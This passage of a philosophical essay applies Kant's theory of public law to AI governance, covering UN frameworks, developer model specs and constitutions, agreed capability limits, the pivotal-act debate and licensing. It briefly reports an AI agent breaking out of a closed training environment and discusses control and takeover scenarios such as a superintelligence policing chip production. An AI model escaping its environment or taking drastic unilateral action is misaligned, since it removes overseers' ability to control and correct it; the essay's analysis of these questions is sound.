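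Almost every state is a member of the UN, so a framework negotiated there could come much closer to an omnilateral will than the Paris Call does. The difference matters most to countries with no large AI companies. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said small states often have no say in the rules that affect them.

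If the United States and China wrote the framework and the other members could only comment on it, it would still be unilateral toward most of the world, because those members would have no share in making the law. By Kant's standards, it also matters whether the participating governments represent their people, and many of them don't.

The framework would also not automatically have any power. Guterres asked for oversight that is independent and credible, which describes a judge or an inspector more than an enforcer. If inspectors found that an American or Chinese developer had ignored the common safety measures, they could publish their findings, and other countries could close their markets to the developer. To do more, the UN would need the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The framework would then be roughly as strong as Kant's congress, although with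 clearer rules to apply.

A government that acted alone against a foreign project would have only its own opinion that the project was dangerous. Under a shared framework, it could cite a rule that both countries had accepted and a finding by inspectors whom neither controlled. It would still need authority to use force, but it would no longer be judge in its own case. A state that had helped to block the framework could hardly complain afterwards that no common rules existed.

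Mottley suggested a protection that small states could adopt on their own. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, she agreed and said it should be a condition of buying them. Kant's theory doesn't rule this out, since Barbados would be setting terms for what it buys and uses on its own territory. The switch would protect Barbadians from a model that their banks and hospitals relied on, but not from a dangerous system in another country that could harm them without having any customers in Barbados.

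## A company making rules for advanced AI that bind everyone

A company has even less authority over outsiders than a state does, because a state at least makes law for its own people. A company's shareholders may vote on its directors, but they vote as owners, and most of the people its products affect own no shares.

A company is also much easier to control than a state. Kant argues that states may not be compelled because they already have public law within them, which a company lacks. American courts can order OpenAI to change a product, and officers can enforce the order without starting a war. A court in Nairobi could issue the same order, but if the company has no office or money in Kenya, Kenyans depend on what the American government is willing to do for them.

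An AI developer can set terms for its users, decide how its own models behave, agree on limits with other developers, or use its technical lead to stop everyone else from building advanced AI. A developer that stops everyone else is clearly claiming authority over people who never agreed to it. The other three activities mostly change what is available to people, although each can also become a claim to such authority. These conclusions are again inferences from Kant's theory.

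### Terms of use and rules for models

Someone who opens an account with a developer accepts its terms of service. If the terms forbid using the model to send spam, they bind her because she agreed to them, but not her neighbour, who has no account. This is an ordinary contract, and a court can usually refuse to enforce a term that is legally unfair.

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It therefore organised the rules around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

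OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the outer boundaries. Developers who build applications on its models can direct the models within those boundaries, and users can direct them within what the developers allow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the revision, gives two examples. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the rule against helping a user make a bomb, but a user can override the default rule against abuse by asking the model to make fun of her.

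If a model refuses to write a satirical song, the user loses an option but has no new duty. She can write the song herself or try another model. A printer who turns down a pamphlet leaves its author in the same position, and on Kant's account neither refusal wrongs anyone.

OpenAI is wary of claiming more than this. It doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality for a very large number of people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes the company warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". But OpenAI still decides which rules no user may override, so it still makes some moral judgments for all those people.

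Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. On the document's web page, Anthropic calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, though some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

Anthropic uses the word "constitution" for a document that describes the character it wants its product, Claude, to have. A state's constitution establishes who may make law for a people and limits what those lawmakers may do. Anthropic can also rewrite its document, and Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the company leaves open who may amend it and how. He thinks it is much too early to make amendments difficult, since the document is at best a second draft.

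The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content, makes a stronger complaint. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, it objects that Anthropic gives directions to Claude but no assurances to users, who have no way to seek redress if something goes wrong. Anthropic could partly fix this by publishing a list of users' rights and appointing independent people to hear complaints. But Anthropic could also abolish both, so users would still need public law to secure those rights.

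A model's behaviour can also affect people who don't use it. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision lets users explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects, which OpenAI had not previously allowed. The change may make little practical difference, but the people affected by side effects are often strangers. If a model deletes a stranger's files while carrying out a task, the user's permission doesn't justify the deletion, because the files didn't belong to the user.

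### When people cannot avoid a model

The comparison with the printer works only if people can go to another printer. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundation for society, like basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason to impose few rules that limit intellectual freedom. Suppose nearly every employer in a town uses the same model to sort job applications, and the model ranks anyone with a long gap between jobs near the bottom. An applicant with such a gap never accepted the developer's terms and has no new duty, but she still can't find work.

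In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that companies in this position already govern. Social media platforms decide whose speech reaches an audience, and search engines influence what people learn about an election or a disease. Abiri thinks the leading AI developers exercise similar public authority when they choose the principles and safety rules that affect what people around the world can do with a model.

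Kant would resist calling this authority, since the company hasn't put the applicant under an obligation. But he is also concerned about one person's freedom depending on another's choice. Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* illustrates this with the example of roads. If private owners held all the land around a woman's house, she could visit a willing neighbour only with the permission of everyone whose land lay between them. No owner would wrong her by refusing, but her dealings with other people would depend entirely on the owners' choices. Ripstein concludes that the state has to provide public roads.

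By the same reasoning, if people need one company's model to find work or see a doctor, their government has to make sure they can do these things without depending on the company's goodwill. It could run a public alternative, or require the company to serve everyone on reasonable terms, as English law long required of innkeepers. The distinction between changing people's circumstances and commanding them still holds for the company, but it doesn't excuse a government that leaves people dependent on its goodwill.

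The distinction no longer holds when a public office makes a model compulsory. Suppose a city accepts applications for housing benefit only through a chatbot, and the chatbot's developer bars it from answering questions about eviction. Because applicants have to use the chatbot, a private company's rule now affects what they can get from the state. The city can't defend this by saying the company was free to change its product, because the city has given a private party a power that belongs to public law.

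### Limits that developers agree on

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

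Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents broke out of a closed training environment, and that the pause put the company at a real disadvantage.

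They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. A lower score is better, and a score of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a few days earlier. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki accepts that publishing OpenAI's scores tells competitors where it stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

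Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He describes Pachocki's idea as each developer individually adopting "common limits" and promising not to cross them until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

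But Kaplan doubts that loss is a good enough basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Developers could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much this matters, using models that anyone can download. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

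Downes's (2026) short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, which shares its title with OpenAI's post, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is harsh, but Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if a developer didn't. The disagreement about perplexity shows why the choice of measure matters. Several measures might work, just as several rules for acquiring land might, but even careful developers would still need someone to choose one.

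Kant has no objection to developers making promises to each other. If OpenAI and Anthropic agree to hold back their next models, their customers must wait, and a third developer may carry on. The agreement is still subject to public law. Competition authorities might object to rival companies jointly delaying their products, and Altman and Brockman themselves say that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The companies can't exempt themselves from public law, though a legislature could permit the agreement.

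A limit also implies that developers may build anything below it. If they are wrong about what is safe, a farmer in Peru may suffer. They can't accept that risk on his behalf by agreeing among themselves, just as two neighbours can't decide for a third that it is safe to burn rubbish next to his barn.

Altman and Brockman seem to accept part of this point, since they say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists among the company's aims making AI safety a universal practice "backstopped by law". OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore present their own limits as provisional, in something like Kant's sense, until public authorities settle the matter. To be credible, they would have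 to support such a law even if it set stricter limits than their own.

### The pivotal act debate

In AI safety, a "pivotal act" is a drastic step that would stop anyone from building AI that destroys the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, has used the example of burning all GPUs, the chips used to train advanced models, to illustrate how drastic such an act might have to be. He did not mean it as an actual plan.

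The argument for a pivotal act begins with the worry behind the vulnerable world hypothesis, that a single careless actor could cause a catastrophe. Even if a careful developer keeps its own AI safe, a careless rival may build a similar system a year or two later. If governments are too slow or too divided to stop the rival, the careful developer may be the only one who can. The argument concludes that the developer should use its AI to prevent all dangerous AI while it still has the lead.

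In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that developers shouldn't plan to shut down everyone else's projects by force. A company with such a plan gives its rivals good reason to fear it. They may race to build advanced AI first and stop sharing safety research with the company. Governments may also see it as a threat. Critch also doubted that one company had to stop the other projects by itself, since it could show governments the evidence of danger and let them control the chips.

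Critch distinguished the goal of a world safe from dangerous AI from the single act that is supposed to achieve it. He thought it was safer for many institutions and states to reach that goal piece by piece. One of his examples was an "immune system" for AI, which would include a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI.

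Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and some countries would refuse. He asked what would happen to those countries and who would control the devices. Other defenders of pivotal acts objected that Critch was discouraging people from discussing something humanity might need. They also worried that involving more institutions would slow the most careful developers while careless ones continued.

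Critics of pivotal acts answered that the idea draws attention to a few dramatic moves and away from many smaller changes that could together make AI development safer. The dispute is partly about how AI will progress. Small changes may come too late if capabilities jump suddenly, but if capabilities grow more smoothly, other people will have more chances to act and the case for one company taking control is weaker.

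Critch's worry about rivals closely resembles Kant's publicity test, which rules out the small states' plan to attack a powerful neighbour because announcing the plan would defeat it. A company planning a pivotal act is in a similar position unless it is already too strong for anyone to resist, and that strength wouldn't make its plan just.

Yudkowsky is right that Critch's process would still involve force. For Kant, law always needs an enforcer, so force alone isn't an objection. It matters more whether the people under surveillance help make the rules. Critch's process could let them, but if a few governments and companies ran it, they would still be imposing a unilateral will on everyone else.

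A company acting alone has a weaker claim than a state that bombs a foreign laboratory. The state can at least say that it acts for its own citizens, but nobody has authorised the company to act for anyone. The law of the company's own country also forbids it to destroy other people's property, except perhaps to stop an attack that is under way or about to begin.

None of this is likely to persuade someone who thinks everyone will otherwise die, and Kant's theory has no comfortable answer to that case. But the danger alone doesn't justify a pivotal act. The company would also have to control its AI, judge correctly when to use it, and give up its power afterwards. Giving up power would be a particular problem, because people could start making chips again and somebody would have to keep stopping them.

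If an AI system did this policing, people would live under the kind of authority that Rost (2026) examines in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost imagines a superintelligence with limited powers to govern and applies six tests, including whether people can correct it and hold it to account. It fails four. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of the failures, but not people's inability to follow its reasons or to challenge its decisions effectively. He draws on the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing more than others doesn't give anyone a right to rule them, and on Philip Pettit's view that even a kind ruler dominates people who can't contest what the ruler does. Kant makes much the same complaint when he calls benevolent government despotism.

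Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic. *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* describes this safeguard but objects that the constitution works well enough to make people complacent about who should write such rules. The safeguard could be valuable if a few executives tried to misuse the model. But Anthropic trains Claude and can amend the constitution, so the company as a whole is limited only by its own decision to keep the rule.

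### Letting the public write the rules

Abiri thinks the public needs a share in writing these rules. He distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether an AI system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns who had the right to choose them. Social media gave many more people a way to speak, but it still faced questions of legitimacy because people asked why a few companies should decide who gets heard. Abiri thinks Meta's Oversight Board can make the company apply its rules more fairly, but can't justify Meta's making them.

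Abiri's earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI* (2025), proposed that citizens deliberate on the principles developers use to train their models. Special AI courts would then apply the principles to particular cases, and developers would use the decisions in training. His 2026 paper recommends placing important rules in institutions that a people already recognises, explaining those rules in terms familiar to that people, and giving anyone affected an impartial review that can change the rule as well as the decision.

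Anthropic tried something similar on a small scale in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a test model on the results. OpenAI collects public comments on the Model Spec, but its own staff approve the final text. These exercises can improve the rules and may reveal mistakes that employees would miss. But the companies can ignore the results, so the participants are advisers rather than lawmakers.

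Even a binding public process might not satisfy Kant. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. People can believe this of a ruler who has no right to rule, and principles can be popular even if a mistreated minority could not possibly agree to them. Abiri also calls for impartial review, which comes closer to Kant's requirements because it gives people a judge other than the company.

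Letting governments write the rules can also give a bad government control over models' output. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese user might well prefer rules written by a foreign company. Kant would have trouble defending her choice, because he thought even bad governments had authority over their subjects. But he also defended people's freedom to criticise their government in print, and a model that refuses to discuss the government's failings would be little help with that.

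It is also unclear which public should write the rules. Abiri says that a claim to rightful authority needs a credible link to "an identifiable political community", but a model with users in Brazil, Kenya and Japan has no single community of that kind.

### Whether a government's licence is enough

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring every developer of advanced AI to obtain a licence, and a public agency approves the rules for each model after a hearing. This would do a lot to answer the objection that nobody authorised the company, because Americans' representatives would have made the law, and an American who disagreed with the agency could take it to court. The company would be like the inventor with a patent, using a power that public law had given it. But the law would have to offer licences to all developers on the same terms. If a president simply allowed a favoured company to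 go ahead, this would look more like a private bargain than public law.

Outside the United States, the licence would show only that the American government had given its permission. The English East India Company had a similar problem. Its 1600 charter from Elizabeth I authorised it to trade and kept other English merchants out, but could not give it authority over the people of Bengal, whom it came to rule after winning battles there in 1757 and 1764. The Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, but only after it had defeated his army. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant condemned Europeans who brought soldiers to India on the pretext of setting up trading posts and then oppressed the inhabitants.

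Other countries can partly solve the problem by issuing their own licences. Kenya could approve the rules for any model sold there, and Japan could require different ones. Each people would have a say in how models behave in its own territory, which would provide the political communities Abiri wants. Small countries would have less bargaining power, since a developer could leave their market instead of changing its model.

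A Kenyan licence doesn't protect Kenyans if the danger comes from a data centre in Texas. If an experiment there could kill them, the American agency's approval means only that a foreign government has considered the risk, perhaps very carefully, and decided that they should bear it.

A licence wouldn't justify a pivotal act either. If the American government authorised a company to destroy chips in China, the company would be acting as its agent. The American government has no right to impose such a ban on China, so it can't give a company that right.

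Aviation offers a better model. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which almost every state has joined, members must recognise each other's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly, as long as the requirements behind them meet the minimum standards set under the convention. An American certificate is valid in Kenya because both countries accepted this arrangement, and Kenya has a vote in the organisation that oversees the standards.

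An AI licence could work similarly if states first agreed on minimum standards for testing and safeguards. But while a country can keep a foreign aircraft out of its airspace if it doubts that the aircraft meets the standards, it may be unable to keep out an AI system that can spread over the internet. It would therefore need a way to challenge the licence before the developer started training.
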